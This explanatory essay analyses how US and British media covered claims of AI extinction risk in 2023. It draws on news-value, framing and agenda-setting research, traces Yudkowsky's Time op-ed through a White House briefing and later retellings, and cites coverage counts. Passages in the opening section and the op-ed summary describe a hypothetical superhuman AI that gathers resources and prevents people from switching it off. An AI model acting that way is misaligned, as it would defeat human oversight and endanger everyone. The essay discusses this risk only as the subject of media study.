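# News media dynamics behind 2023 coverage of AI extinction risk

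## What happened in 2023, and how editors decide what is news

In 2023, newspapers, magazines and broadcasters in the United States and Britain took up the claim that artificial intelligence could kill every human being. Philosophers and computer scientists had argued about it for two decades, mostly in books and specialist forums, and newspapers occasionally covered it when someone like Stephen Hawking repeated it. Between the end of March and the end of May 2023, it reached the opinion pages of *Time*, a White House press briefing and many front pages.

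Editors may have covered the claim because it seemed new, because experts were arguing about it in public, because famous people had endorsed it, or because readers were sharing it. All four explanations can seem right at once, so it helps to define each one before looking at the evidence.

### The claim and the nearer harms

The argument that AI could cause human extinction is roughly as follows. Several companies are trying to build AI systems that outperform people at almost every kind of intellectual work. Nobody has a reliable method for making such a system pursue the aims its builders intended. A system that had different aims and planned better than people would have reason to gather resources and prevent anyone from switching it off, and people might not survive that. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small Californian non-profit, also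 argued in Time that engineers rarely get anything right "on the first really critical try", and that a failure here would leave nobody alive to try again.

Some people held a much stronger version of this view than others. Yudkowsky wrote that building a superhuman AI would most likely kill everyone on Earth, in a passage that Fox News quoted in *White House responds to concerns about AI development*. The hundreds of researchers and executives who signed the extinction statement two months later endorsed only the claim that the risk deserves priority. A reader could accept their claim and still think Yudkowsky's absurd.

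Existing AI systems can cause harms such as voice-cloning fraud, biased hiring and job losses. These harms affect some people and not others, and investigators can count them. Extinction would happen once, to everybody, and the argument that AI could cause it concerns systems that did not exist in 2023. "Existential risk" is a wider term than "extinction risk" because it also covers futures where people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs or most of what they might have achieved. Journalists did not always distinguish the two terms. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023), for instance, introduces a statement about extinction as a warning of a "potentially existential threat".

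### From ChatGPT to the cover of Time

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could try for free, on 30 November 2022. In *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, a survey of British newspaper stories, Brigitte Nerlich (2023) says it led to a surge in ordinary people using AI and in experts talking about existential risk with new urgency.

The pause letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. One paragraph raises concerns about propaganda, automated jobs and "loss of control of our civilization", but the word "extinction" does not appear in the letter. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, dates the letter 22 March. *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter pleading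 for safer AI systems*, published by the Quebec research institute Mila, says that Bengio, Mila's founder, signed on 29 March, which is also the date in news reports.

Also on 29 March, *Time* published Yudkowsky's op-ed, which demanded a worldwide shutdown. The Independent reported that the Fox News reporter Peter Doocy asked the president's press secretary about the op-ed's prediction at the next day's White House briefing (*Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre*, 2023).

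News broke on 1 May that Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, had left Google and was warning about the technology. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released the extinction statement. Its signatories, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as nuclear war and pandemics. In June *Time* put the words "The End of Humanity" on its cover.

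Only the first of these events involved a new piece of technology. The others were letters, articles, a question and a resignation.

### News values

A news value is a property of an event or claim that makes editors more likely to publish it. The idea owes most to *The Structure of Foreign News*, by the Oslo peace researchers Galtung and Ruge (1965). The paper compares the world to a radio dial on which every station transmits all the time, but a listener can attend to very few, and some signals are easier to notice than others. It proposes twelve properties that help an event get noticed, including unexpectedness, bad consequences, the involvement of elite people, and lack of ambiguity.

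They called another of the twelve "frequency", meaning how closely the time an event takes matches the time between issues of a newspaper. In their example, the construction of a dam goes on for years without a story, and then the inauguration makes the news. Journalists use the term "news peg" for a dated event, like the inauguration, that gives an outlet a reason to run a story now. The argument that AI might cause extinction had no date of its own, but an open letter or a resignation could serve as a peg for it.

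Galtung and Ruge also thought that once a story is selected, each person who handles it between event and reader plays up whatever made it newsworthy. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) may be a small example. The signatories had said that the risk should be a priority "alongside" nuclear war. Before any journalist had handled the story, the release's headline made the stronger claim that the risk was "on Scale with Nuclear War".

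All this was conjecture, as the two researchers themselves warned. In *What Is News?*, two British journalism lecturers, Harcup and O'Neill (2001), tested the twelve factors on 1,276 lead stories from the pages of three national newspapers and drew up their own list of ten values. A second article, also called *What is news?* (Harcup and O'Neill, 2016), repeated the exercise on 711 page leads from ten papers and found bad news in 442 of them, surprise in 345 and celebrity in 145. Harcup and O'Neill then made conflict, previously part of "bad news", a separate value and added "shareability" for stories that editors think people will share and comment on through social media. Four values on the current list, surprise, conflict, celebrity and shareability, correspond fairly closely to the four explanations for 2023.

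Harcup and O'Neill studied only stories that editors had already chosen. Bad news appeared in 62 per cent of them, but nobody knows how much bad news the same editors rejected that month, so it is hard to say how much being bad improved a story's chances. The coding also cannot separate the reason for picking a story from the way a reporter wrote it up. Harcup and O'Neill acknowledge this, and they also acknowledge the role of luck, since a planned story sometimes falls through at the last minute and a discarded one takes its place.

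### Frames and agendas

The same story can be framed in different ways. A frame selects and emphasises parts of a matter so that the story presents it as being about one thing rather than another. According to Entman (1993), in *Framing*, a frame usually defines a problem, names a cause, passes a moral judgement or recommends a remedy, though it need not do all four. Entman's clearest illustration is an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600. When they described one programme as saving 200 people for certain, 72 per cent preferred it to a gamble, compared with 22 per cent when they described it as one under which 400 people would die.

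Reporters could frame the extinction statement in several ways, including as a danger facing everyone or as a conflict between camps. The Columbia Journalism Review had material for the conflict frame, because the linguist Emily Bender accused the AI industry of crying monster to distract people from data theft, energy use and bias. Entman cautions that finding a frame in a text does not show that it swayed anyone, because readers bring frames of their own.

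Agenda-setting, a more modest idea than persuasion, is the effect of coverage on which subjects people think important. The political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". McCombs and Shaw tested this in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). During the 1968 presidential campaign, they asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the key issues, regardless of what politicians were saying. They also measured how much major coverage each issue received in the newspapers, magazines and television news that served the town. The correlation between this coverage and the importance voters gave each issue was .967, where 1 would be a perfect match.

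McCombs and Shaw did not treat that startling number as proof, because they had compared voters as a group with the media as a group, at one moment. Voters and editors might both have been reacting to the Vietnam War. The result does support a pattern that any later test would have to find, in which the issues that get more news coverage are the ones that concern the public more.

Outlets also influence one another's choice of stories, which researchers call intermedia agenda-setting. Journalists rarely have much contact with their readers, so they look to other newsrooms to judge what matters, and they dislike being beaten to a story. *The Contingency of Intermedia Agenda Setting* (Vliegenthart and Walgrave, 2008) tracked 25 issues across nine Belgian newspapers and television channels over eight years. Attention to an issue in one outlet best predicted attention in another one day later,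 and newspapers led television more than the reverse. The data end in 2000, before social media, so the details may have changed. Still, a television reporter asking on 30 March about a magazine article of 29 March fits this pattern.

### Four explanations that could be wrong

Galtung and Ruge suggested scoring an event from 0 to 12, one point for each news value it has, and supposed for the sake of argument that a score of six would get it into print. There are 924 ways to reach six. One news value can make up for the lack of another, so an analyst can find something on the list to account for any published story. *International News*, a later critique in the same journal, objected that the theory as a whole may be impossible to disprove, and that most attempts to test it had ignored data from outside the media. For 2023, such data would include a record of warnings that nobody covered.

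A narrower claim about one property can be tested, though. One such claim is that editors ran extinction stories in 2023 because something about them was new or unexpected. The warning itself was not new, since Nerlich found a British newspaper article on AI and existential risk from 2007. The new element may have been a chatbot that readers could try for themselves, or alarm from people who had built the technology. It would count against this explanation if earlier warnings without any such element drew just as much coverage, or if coverage in 2023 rose and fell with no relation to new developments. Continued coverage is harder to interpret, because Galtung and Ruge thought a subject tends to stay in the news simply because it is already there.

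According to the conflict explanation, editors chose the subject because experts disagreed about it in public. If so, disputed warnings should have received more space than undisputed ones. A run of prominent stories with no dissenting views would be evidence against this explanation, as would a surge in coverage that began before critics replied. A critic quoted late in a story is only weak evidence for it, because reporters often call one after an editor has approved the story.

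Prominence is the attention a person or institution attracts by being well known, regardless of expertise. If prominence explains the 2023 coverage, the same warning from an obscure source would have received little. Yudkowsky's op-ed is some evidence against this explanation, because few newspaper readers had heard of him. But most of them had heard of *Time*, which published it. A fair test would compare warnings with similar content and timing but different signatories, and few such warnings exist.

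A story goes viral when people pass it on, which is different from drawing many readers on the publisher's own site. The virality explanation is that outlets covered extinction because people were sharing stories about it, or because editors expected them to. This explanation would fail if extinction stories spread no further than other stories about AI, or if the sharing began only after newsrooms had committed to the coverage for other reasons. Viral stories also need not involve prominent people or institutions. Harcup and O'Neill found powerful people or institutions in 216 of their 711 page leads, but in only 3 of the 25 British news stories that people shared most on Facebook and Twitter in 2014. The sample of 25 is tiny, but it suggests that sharers and editors may prefer different stories.

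None of the four covers the possible effect of a well-prepared press release. In reviewing earlier research, Harcup and O'Neill note that understaffed newsrooms are more likely to take up a story that arrives with one. The Center for AI Safety sent out a headline, quotations and a list of notable signatories. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, told the *New York Times* that a long menu of proposals would have diluted the message. If the extinction statement did better in the press than the arguments behind it, the way it was presented may be part of the reason.

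### Why a claim gets covered and whether it is true

Even if one of these explanations were completely right, and editors ran extinction stories only because famous people had signed a letter, we still wouldn't know whether the danger was real. Galtung and Ruge's half-built dam existed even when no newspaper mentioned it, and a false rumour that it had burst would have made the front page.

According to the Columbia Journalism Review, some critics of the extinction statement thought industry leaders were exaggerating the threat to make themselves look both powerful and responsible. That may be why certain executives signed, and it would be a good reason to discount their word. But it does not weaken the argument about machines with the wrong aims, because people with nothing to sell make the same argument. Supporters of the statement could not treat front-page coverage as confirmation either,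 since editors had not checked whether AI would kill everyone and had no way to do so.

Hinton is a harder case because he is both famous and an expert. His fame explains why so many people heard his warning, but a warning from a researcher who helped invent a technology is also some evidence about that technology, and it would be the same evidence if no newspaper had printed it.

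## The Time op-ed and the question at the White House

Of the events of spring 2023, Yudkowsky's op-ed is the easiest to trace from author to reader. Its full text is available, as is an official transcript of the White House briefing where a reporter quoted it the next afternoon, and several outlets wrote about the op-ed or the briefing soon afterwards. Comparing these documents shows which parts of the argument for extinction risk each writer kept or left out.

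### What Yudkowsky argued

Yudkowsky's op-ed in *Time* begins with the pause letter, which had come out the same day. He respected the people who had signed it and thought a six-month pause would be better than nothing. He had not signed because he thought it was "understating the seriousness of the situation" and asking for too little. *Time*'s contributor page, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, lists the piece as "The Open Letter on AI Doesn't Go Far Enough". Its other, blunter title is "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down".

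The letter had warned about AI that could compete with people at ordinary tasks. Yudkowsky thought the real danger would start later, when a system became smarter than people, and that a laboratory might pass this point without noticing. He wrote that the most likely result of building such a system under anything like present conditions is that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He described this as "the obvious thing that would happen", not a remote chance.

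Yudkowsky argued that nobody knows how to make an AI care about people, so a superhuman AI built now would probably not care about them and could use the atoms in their bodies for something else. He wrote that people would lose any contest with it, as a ten-year-old would lose at chess to Stockfish 15, a program far stronger than any human player. He also thought it would not stay confined to computers for long. Some laboratories already make proteins to order from DNA sequences that customers email to them, and he thought a clever enough AI could use these laboratories to build artificial life forms.

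Yudkowsky then argued that there was not enough time to make superhuman AI safe. It had taken more than 60 years to get from the first work on AI to the systems of 2023, and he wrote that solving safety might take at least half as long. OpenAI planned to have a future AI work out how to make AI safe, which he thought should make any sensible person panic, and he wrote that DeepMind had no plan at all. He also said that many researchers privately expected a catastrophe but kept working because they assumed others would carry on if they quit.

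An AI that doesn't care about people might leave them alone, and apart from the remark about atoms, Yudkowsky left out the usual reply about resources and off switches, which a newcomer would need. He also became more certain as he went on, moving from "most likely result" in the early paragraphs to a flat statement by the end that if the work goes ahead "everyone will die, including children who did not choose this". Shortly before his demands, he quoted an email from his partner about a child called Nina, who had lost a tooth on the day his partner saw how well GPT-4 did on standardised tests.

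The main demand was an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Governments would shut down the big clusters of GPUs, the chips used for this, and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone could use for training, and lower the cap over the years as algorithms became more efficient. Yudkowsky would have liked one exemption, for AI that solves problems in biology and is not trained on internet text, but he would drop it at once if it complicated matters.

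He also wrote that if intelligence showed a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, other countries should be less afraid of a war than of a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He asked diplomats to make it explicit that preventing extinction by AI is "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange", and said allied nuclear powers should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" if that would reduce the risk from large training runs.

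### The briefing of 30 March

The White House briefing ran from 2:32 to 3:28 on Thursday afternoon, according to the transcript. Much of it concerned Evan Gershkovich, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter whom Russia had just detained on spying charges. Reporters also asked about gun laws after a school shooting in Nashville, bank failures and the federal budget. Immediately before AI came up, a reporter asked Karine Jean-Pierre, the press secretary, whether President Biden would throw out the first pitch at a baseball game that season, calling it "not a life-or-death question".

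Peter Doocy of Fox News then told her that a thousand of the world's smartest people saw profound risks in AI and wanted the government to regulate it, and asked whether it would. She checked that he meant the letter "released yesterday", then replied that it raised matters the administration had already addressed in its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles from October 2022 about safety, civil rights and civil liberties. She said a "comprehensive process" was under way and she had nothing to announce.

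Doocy's second question was about the op-ed. He said an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was warning that "literally everyone on Earth will die" without an indefinite pause on AI development, and he asked Jean-Pierre whether she would agree "that does not sound good". The transcript records laughter, first in the room and then from Jean-Pierre, who told him his delivery was "quite something".

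This was a fair summary of Yudkowsky's position, though Doocy merged two parts of the op-ed. Yudkowsky predicted that everyone would die if somebody built a superhuman AI, and separately called for an indefinite halt to prevent this. Doocy did not mention Yudkowsky, *Time*, the reasons for the prediction, or the airstrikes.

"It sounds crazy. But is it?" Doocy went on. Jean-Pierre again cited the process and the blueprint, and said that the White House had seen "the letter". She can only have meant the pause letter, which does not mention extinction. She used the phrase "comprehensive process" five times during the exchange but did not say whether anyone in the administration found the prediction plausible.

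Doocy's third question was whether Biden worried that AI could become self-aware. Yudkowsky had written that none of the danger depends on whether an AI is conscious, and had mentioned self-awareness only in an aside about whether people might one day owe such systems rights. Jean-Pierre said the administration was taking the subject "very seriously" and that Doocy had laid it out "in a very dramatic way". He asked if anything could be more dramatic than everyone on Earth dying. The room laughed again, and Jean-Pierre said "Thank you for the drama" and moved on.

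Roll Call's (2023) time-stamped transcript shows that 89 seconds passed between the start of Doocy's question about the op-ed and the end of her thanks. The next reporter said "Sorry, a little more serious topic" and asked about Gershkovich. This remark is weak evidence that the press corps dismissed the idea of extinction, because the reporter was returning, after a round of laughter, to a colleague in Russian custody, and would probably have apologised in much the same way after the baseball question.

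### What the retellings kept

Fox News gave the fullest written account of the exchange. It named Yudkowsky, quoted his prediction at more length than Doocy had, and reported that he wanted an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium. It omitted his reasons and the passage about airstrikes. The story was mainly about the administration, which Fox said remained "largely on the sidelines" while senators from both parties called for oversight. When Fox asked Jean-Pierre for further comment, she referred the reporters to the National Security Council, which had not answered more than 24 hours later.

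The Independent's story, *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means* (Asher, 2023), began with the joke. It described the question and the chuckles but named neither Yudkowsky nor *Time*. The story put Doocy's paraphrase about an indefinite pause in quotation marks, as if Yudkowsky had written it. It also attributed the pause letter that Jean-Pierre had seen to Yudkowsky's institute, although a later paragraph correctly credited the Future of Life Institute.

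*Fox’s Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room With Grilling About Slaughter*, from the media news site Mediaite, is mostly a transcript of the part that drew laughter. The site wrote that Doocy had asked about the end of life on Earth "at the hands of self-aware machines". It called this a "robot apocalypse", though neither Yudkowsky nor Doocy had mentioned robots. Doocy had mentioned self-awareness, which was an aside in the op-ed, and Mediaite presented self-aware machines as the threat.

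Both Asher and Mediaite wrongly dated the briefing to Friday. Jean-Pierre had ended it by wishing everybody a great weekend, which may have caused the mistake. Asher also described the question as being about robots, so one writer may have relied on the other, although neither story credits the other. The wrong date matters a little because it makes the op-ed seem to have spread more slowly than it did.

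Other outlets wrote about the op-ed without mentioning the briefing. *An AI researcher who has been warning about the technology*, by Bhaimiya for Business Insider, included Yudkowsky's name, his prediction, his call for a worldwide ban and the sentence about airstrikes. The article describes his warnings over the years as "bombastic". It also presents his claim that AI "does not care for us" as a fact about existing systems, though he was predicting what a superhuman AI would be like if people built it without enough preparation.

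Futurism, a technology news site, quoted more of the reasoning than any of the others and concluded that Yudkowsky's view "may be worth a listen". Its headline, which survives in the Lifeboat Foundation's repost, *Machine Learning Expert Calls for Bombing Data Centers* (2023), gave little hint of this. VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* was the most hostile news story and the only one of the six to quote the sentence about nuclear exchange.

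| Retelling | Names Yudkowsky | Reasons for the danger | Worldwide halt | Airstrike sentence | Laughter at the briefing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fox News | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Asher | No | No | Only as Doocy's "indefinite pause" | No | Yes |
| Mediaite | No | No | Only as Doocy's "indefinite pause" | No | Yes |
| Bhaimiya | Yes | One phrase | Yes | Yes | No |
| Futurism | Yes | Several quotations | Yes | Yes | No |
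| VICE | Yes | Briefly, to dispute them | Yes | Yes | No |

The stories about the briefing all mention the laughter but not the airstrikes, while the stories about the op-ed mention the airstrikes but not the laughter. The most likely reason is that Doocy never mentioned airstrikes, so a reporter writing up his question had no need to. One person following the news that week could have heard that an unnamed expert had made the press secretary laugh, and another that a man called Yudkowsky wanted to bomb datacentres. Neither would have learned much about why he thought AI would kill anyone. Six stories are too few to represent the coverage, and others may have done better.

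### Did the op-ed call for nuclear strikes?

According to VICE, Yudkowsky had told the world to bomb GPU clusters and "threaten to nuke countries that won't stop researching". The op-ed contains no such nuclear threat. Yudkowsky asked nuclear powers to accept a risk of nuclear exchange, but he did not propose that they start one.

VICE's headline is easier to defend than that sentence. Yudkowsky ranked preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, so he would presumably choose nuclear war if the only alternative were extinction. Someone certain that advanced AI will kill everybody could hardly rank them differently, because most nuclear wars would leave survivors. The headline omits this belief, which explains the ranking.

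VICE had another objection, which applies to any reading of the sentence. An American airstrike on a Chinese datacentre, or a Chinese one on a datacentre in San Antonio, would start a war between nuclear powers, whatever weapons the first attacker used. Such a war could kill billions of people, all to prevent something VICE regarded as a fantasy. VICE thought governments should deal with the harms AI was already causing, such as facial recognition systems that had led to innocent Black people being jailed.

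In *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)*, a column for the technology newsletter Pirate Wires, Solana quoted both disputed sentences word for word and was still appalled. Solana objected that the airstrikes were a concrete proposal for violence while the danger from AI was speculation, but did not accuse Yudkowsky of wanting to launch nuclear weapons. Solana doubted that Yudkowsky would personally attack anyone, but warned, "You're going to get someone killed," out of worry that unstable readers might take the prediction literally.

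Yudkowsky replied on Twitter, and one repost of the *Time* piece includes his replies as addenda. In the addendum of 30 March, he argued that every law ultimately rests on force, because people who defy it go to jail and the police may shoot them if they try to escape. He said that an honest writer admits this, but that most people who say they oppose violence do not mean that they oppose policing or taxes. He thought critics were blurring the difference between lawful and unlawful force. As an example, he said it would be wrong to shoot a city councillor for enforcing bad housing rules, even though those rules also ultimately depend on force.

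The next day he explained that he had meant countries should be ready to destroy a dangerous datacentre even if it belonged to a nuclear power that threatened to retaliate. The nuclear exchange he had mentioned was one the other side might start. He still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first, and saw no reason to use them on datacentres when conventional weapons would do. He said he had spelled out the threat because it is dangerous for governments to be vague about what would make them fight, and he blamed such vagueness for the start of both world wars.

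This settles what Yudkowsky meant, and the original wording supports him. It doesn't fully answer the critics, partly because the two addenda are somewhat hard to reconcile. In the first, he defends the op-ed as a call for law, but the airstrike sentence concerns a country that is outside the agreement and so would have broken no promise. On 31 March he conceded that most treaties bind only their signatories and that striking a non-signatory would be extraordinary. He cited as precedent Israel's 1981 bombing of Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor. Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so the precedent is of little help in judging the case that worried VICE.

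The practical disagreement is whether a clear warning would prevent a war or cause one. If Russia or China believed that the allies would really strike, it might never build the datacentre, and no strike would be needed. If it doubted them, or decided that no great power could give in to such a demand, the warning would have committed both sides to a war. VICE called the idea that one nuclear superpower could talk another out of AI research "asinine". Yudkowsky did not expect governments to adopt his proposal either, and wrote that he expected everyone to die.

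The dispute over Yudkowsky's words revived after an attack in April 2026. According to a criminal complaint cited in Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, a 20-year-old man threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of OpenAI's chief executive and then threatened to kill everyone at the company's headquarters. Shapira, the host of a debate series, devoted much of an episode to the correct reading of the op-ed and maintained that it had the same structure as any other proposal for international law. Yudkowsky returned to the difference between lawful force and other violence in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. None of this shows that the attacker had read the op-ed.

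### Why this warning reached the briefing room

Yudkowsky wrote in the op-ed that he had spent 20 years trying to get people in the AI industry to take the danger seriously, so the argument alone had not been enough to prompt a question at the White House. On 29 March he had the pause letter as a news peg and a famous magazine to publish him. The op-ed gave Doocy a reason to ask his question, which then became the peg for stories in the Independent and Mediaite.

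The prediction was short and hard to misunderstand, which helped it get coverage. Galtung and Ruge had listed lack of ambiguity among their news values, and "literally everyone on Earth will die" has very little ambiguity. Five of the six retellings include those exact words, while VICE quoted his next sentence instead. The claim was also about as bad as news can be, and it came up unexpectedly, just after people in the room had been talking about baseball.

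Prominence played a part, though not Yudkowsky's. Doocy began with the pause letter's thousand signatories, Fox reminded readers that Elon Musk was one of them, and the exchange took place at the White House. Doocy got an answer without naming Yudkowsky. He may have needed the letter to make his second question respectable, or he might have asked it anyway. He must have seen or heard of the op-ed somehow, which would have been much less likely if it had appeared on a specialist forum.

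The exchange involved conflict between a Fox reporter and a Democratic administration, but a dispute among experts about extinction is harder to find. None of the three stories about the briefing quoted a scientist who thought Yudkowsky was wrong. This is mild evidence against the idea that disagreement over the risk attracted editors, although three stories are far too few to rule it out.

Slashdot's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need To Shut It All Down* shared the op-ed with the technology forum's readers on the day it came out and drew 352 comments. It is hard to know whether that is a lot without the counts for other stories on the forum. Solana called the op-ed "wildly successful" as "memetic warfare", meaning that it was made to spread, but gave no figures. It is also unclear whether Doocy came across the op-ed because people were sharing it.

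The larger difficulty is that the possible causes coincided. ChatGPT was four months old, the pause letter had come out that day, and Yudkowsky's op-ed had appeared in *Time*, so this one case can't show which of them the question depended on.

The laughter probably both spread the claim and turned it into a joke, as people have said. Asher's headline leads with the press secretary laughing, and without that laugh the Independent might have had no story. But the prediction reached new readers through the laugh, without its author or its reasons, which made it easier to dismiss. The laughter in the briefing room is a poor guide to what those readers concluded, and researchers later showed people the op-ed and a Fox clip in an experiment. Fox's reporters, at least, did not treat the question as only a joke, since they were still waiting for the National Security Council to answer it a day later.

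## How much coverage there was, and how much of it was about extinction

Measuring how much attention the press as a whole gave to extinction requires counting stories across many outlets, not just the six about one op-ed. Stories about AI, stories about its dangers, and stories about extinction need separate counts, but people sometimes quote a figure for one as if it were for another.

The number of stories that mention extinction can rise even as their share of AI coverage falls. Suppose a newspaper runs ten stories about AI one month, one of which mentions extinction, and a year later runs a hundred, five of which do. Its readers now see five times as many extinction stories, but the share of the paper's AI coverage that mentions extinction has halved. So extinction stories could have been everywhere in 2023 and still have been a tiny part of AI coverage.

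### The flood of stories about AI

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) provide the count most directly relevant to the spring of 2023 in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*. They started with a trade magazine's list of the 25 most visited English-language news sites and dropped those that require a subscription, including the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*. This left 18 sites, among them the BBC, CNN, Fox News, the Guardian, the Daily Mail and the Times of India. They used Google to search each site for articles about AI from the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch. The searches returned 15,539 articles, of which 5,846 remained after they removed duplicates, articles in other languages and pages that mentioned AI only outside the main text.

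The 18 sites together published an average of 132 of these articles a month before the launch and 842 a month after it, 6.4 times as many. The researchers call the rise tenfold in their abstract, but their monthly averages don't support that, so sixfold is the safer figure.

Coverage grew much more on some sites than on others, roughly tripling on BuzzFeed and increasing about tenfold on the five Indian sites. Fox News, whose reporter would later raise Yudkowsky's prediction at the White House, published only about 1 per cent of its articles in the sample before the launch. The average article also mentioned AI more often, 11.8 times, up from 8.8.

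Ryazanov and colleagues acknowledge that Google may favour recent pages, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain. If Google does favour them, their searches would have missed more of the older articles and made the growth look larger than it was. Nobody seems to doubt that coverage grew, and another count helps to show when.

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University counted mentions of ChatGPT in a database of online news and an archive of American television. According to the results, reported in CJR's *How the media is covering ChatGPT*, online coverage picked up in January and February 2023, about two months after the launch, when BuzzFeed announced that it would use ChatGPT to create content, Microsoft put a chatbot into its Bing search engine, and Google announced a rival called Bard. Television channels began running stories about chatbots almost every day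 around the same time. The business channel CNBC ran the most, and among the three big cable news networks, CNN and Fox News gave ChatGPT more time than MSNBC did. Six months after its launch, ChatGPT was getting about as much coverage as cryptocurrencies had in 2021, when Bitcoin prices peaked.

The Tow Center's figures cover stories that name ChatGPT, so they don't measure coverage of extinction. They include stories about pupils using ChatGPT to cheat on homework, and leave out stories about extinction that never name it. The figures do show that the surge in coverage had begun at least a month before the pause letter, so that spring's warnings cannot have started it, although they may have added to it.

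### How much of it concerned danger

To find the articles about danger, Ryazanov and colleagues used "semantic frames", which are types of situation that certain words call to mind. The verb "warn", for example, evokes a frame called Warning, in which a speaker warns somebody about a topic. Semantic frames are different from the journalistic frames that Entman described. The researchers used a program to label the frames in all 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI, then picked out 19 frames related to danger, including Warning, Theft, Weapon and Killing.

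The share of articles containing at least one of these frames rose modestly after ChatGPT's release, from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent. The Warning frame increased far more, from 37 appearances in the first six months to 845 in the next six, and its share of all frames about tripled.

The frames closest to extinction did not grow like this. As a share of all frames, Killing rose by about a quarter and Catastrophe fell by about a tenth, and both changes could be due to chance. These frames would also pick up ordinary deaths and disasters, so they measure talk about extinction only crudely, but they show no sign that apocalyptic vocabulary was taking over.

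A sentence can contain a danger frame without presenting AI as the danger, for example if it describes software that catches fraudsters. Two of the researchers therefore read 400 sentences containing danger frames, half from each period, and separately judged AI's role in each. One thought AI was the source of the danger in 35 per cent of the earlier sentences and 64 per cent of the later ones. The other put the figures at 31 and 67.5 per cent. They attributed the shift mostly to particular misuses such as fraud, which chatbots had made easier.

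Sentences about broad or unspecified threats also became more common, rising from 13 to 28 per cent by one reader's count and from 16 to 30.5 per cent by the other's. Some of these sentences were probably about extinction, but a vague reference to "the dangers of AI" could mean almost any harm, and the published percentages do not show how many were about extinction.

The two halves of the year can be compared by multiplying the number of articles by the share that contained a danger frame.

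| Average across the 18 sites | Six months before ChatGPT | Six months after | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Articles about AI, per month | 132 | 842 | 6.4 |
| Share with a danger frame | 37.7% | 44.8% | 1.2 |
| Articles with a danger frame, per month | about 50 | about 377 | 7.6 |

The number of articles with a danger frame grew 7.6-fold, because the sites published 6.4 times as many articles about AI and each was 1.2 times as likely to use that frame. If the share of AI articles with a danger frame had stayed at 37.7 per cent, the sites would still have published about 317 of them a month. The increase in that share accounts for only the remaining 60 a month.

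This probably understates the change in emphasis, because the danger frames of 2023 more often presented AI as the threat. If the 400 sentences are typical, we can roughly correct for this. Danger frames made up about 1.25 times as large a share of all frames as before, and AI was the source of the danger about twice as often. Together, these increases imply that the emphasis on danger from AI grew by a factor of between 2.3 and 2.7. The total number of frames, which measures how much text there was about AI, grew by a factor of 7.6. Even after the correction, the amount of coverage grew much more than the emphasis on danger did.

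The two factors are not fully independent. A story about the pause letter adds to both the number of articles about AI and the number about danger, so some of the growth in AI coverage came from the warnings themselves, though the arithmetic doesn't measure how much. It does suggest that explaining the danger stories has to start with why editors wanted so many stories about AI, and the Tow Center's dates point to ChatGPT and its rivals.

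Articles mentioning both AI and risk also grew as a share of all news, at least in one newspaper. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, searched 387,051 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 for those containing at least one AI term and one risk term. Their share of the newspaper's articles rose from 0.31 per cent in 2016 to 7.70 per cent in 2025, with an especially sharp rise after 2022. The search was loose, since it could count an article that mentioned a chatbot in one paragraph and an unrelated risk in another. But most researchers compare stories about AI only with other stories about AI, and Shen's figure is closer to what someone reading the whole newspaper would have seen.

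### How much of it concerned extinction

Ryazanov and colleagues counted articles that mentioned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people can. They did not count extinction stories, but arguments about extinction tend to concern AI at least as capable as AGI. The number of articles mentioning AGI rose from 15 before ChatGPT to 100 after it, but their share of all AI articles stayed at about 1.9 per cent, which surprised the researchers. AGI seems to have received more coverage because AI as a whole did.

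Their data also end on 31 May 2023, the day after the extinction statement. They cover the pause letter, Yudkowsky's op-ed and Hinton's departure from Google, but almost none of the reporting on the statement, which used the word "extinction" most prominently. A count through the end of June might look different.

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) provide a more direct measure in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They searched GDELT, a large database of online news, for English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 that contained any of 41 AI-related terms. Keeping only national news outlets with a usable rating for political leaning left links to 163,314 articles. They could download 42,853 of these, from 168 outlets in 27 countries. They then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to identify the articles that described negative effects of AI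 and summarise each effect in a sentence. This produced 47,731 summaries from 16,312 articles. They used the same model to sort the summaries into categories.

Existential risks appeared in 7.24 per cent of the 16,312 articles, or about 1,180. Half the articles mentioned what the researchers called societal risks, such as job losses, deception and election interference, and a third mentioned legal and rights-related risks, such as privacy breaches and discrimination. Harms to people's mental lives (14.2 per cent) and harmful content (8.29 per cent) also appeared more often than existential risks, while environmental damage (1.86 per cent) appeared much less often.

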